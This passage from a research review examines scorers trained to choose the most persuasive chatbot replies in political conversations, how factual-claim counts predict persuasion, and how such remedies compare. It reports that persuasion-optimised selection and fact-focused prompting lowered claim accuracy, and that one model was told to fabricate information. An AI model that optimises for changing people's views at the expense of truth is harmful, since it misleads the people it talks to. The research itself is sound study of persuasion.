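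These gains depend on both the scorer's accuracy and how much the candidate replies differ, so they don't show how accurate the scorer was. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of s points and correlate with the scorer's predictions at ρ, choosing the highest-scored of 12 adds about 1.63ρs points per reply. The conversations averaged seven turns, so if the effects of replies add up, a gain of 2.3 points requires ρs to be about 0.2. The correlation would then be 0.4 if s is half a point, or 0.2 if s is one point. The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained less because their candidate replies were more alike.

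### Factual claims and accuracy

The same experiments suggest that the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation can predict persuasion well. GPT-4o counted these claims, and in a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Among eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies, those that produced more claims also tended to change attitudes more. The correlation was 0.77, although with so few strategies the interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

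These are averages over many conversations, so they don't show that counting claims would identify the better of two messages.

The trained scorer must have responded to more than the number of claims. For the open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest may come from choosing more relevant claims or from features that the researchers did not count.

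Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but using the scorer lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points for the open models. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. Still, training a scorer only on attitude change does not teach it to rate true claims above false ones that people believe, so its scores can't measure how honest an argument is.

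### New topics, audiences and models

The scorer worked on persuaders it had not been trained on, but its test was otherwise close to its training. The later experiments used issues already in the training data. The participants came from the same recruitment website, and many took part in more than one experiment, so the total of 76,977 participants includes only 42,357 different people.

Some of what a scorer learns probably applies to new topics. The link between factual claims and attitude change appeared across hundreds of issues, so a preference for informative replies should help elsewhere. Knowing which facts move British adults on one policy is less likely to help with another. Accuracy can vary even among topics in the training data. Labruna and colleagues' network for Gemma was correct about 68% of the time on food, culture, religion and ethics, but about 60% of the time on politics,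 economics, gender and minority rights.

There is less reason to expect a scorer to stay accurate for a different audience. Akbulut and colleagues' results often differed between India and the UK or the US. A scorer trained on data from one country might rank messages correctly in another but misjudge the size of their effects, or it might get both wrong.

Messages from stronger models may also be harder to score because they may all be fluent and informative, with smaller differences between them. Stronger models may also persuade in ways that are rare in the training data. The commercial models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how the scorer would handle today's models. To check for these failures, researchers would have to leave whole topics out of the training data and measure attitude change using new participants and messages from newer models.

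In the table below, changes in accuracy on ChangeMyView are averages over the four models that Labruna and colleagues used in all these tests.

| Remedy | Study | Outcome used in the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt, with reasoning first | Nogueira and colleagues | None, only stability | Unknown; 92% of verdicts unchanged |
| Writing an analysis before the rating | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | −1.7 percentage points |
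| Choosing between replies in random order, without the post | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | +2.3 percentage points over separate ratings |
| Saying that ratings can fall | Labruna and colleagues | Readers' final ratings | Error 0.2 points lower for Gemma, 0.01 for o3 |
| Averaging six strategy scores | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | +1.1 percentage points over a plain rating with the post |
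| Training a network on strategy scores | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | +2.3 percentage points over a plain rating with the post |
| The same, with the initial rating | Labruna and colleagues | Readers' final ratings | Error 0.17 points lower than o3's, possibly without any help from the strategy scores |
| Showing the original post | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | +4.8 percentage points |
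| Adding a participant's profile | Shen and colleagues | Measured attitude change | Correlation up by 0.04 for one model, almost unchanged for three |
| Averaging six general prompts | Labruna and colleagues | Deltas | −0.2 percentage points compared with one prompt |
| Choosing replies with a scorer trained on attitude change | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Measured attitude change | +2.3 points of attitude change for open models, +0.6 for commercial models |
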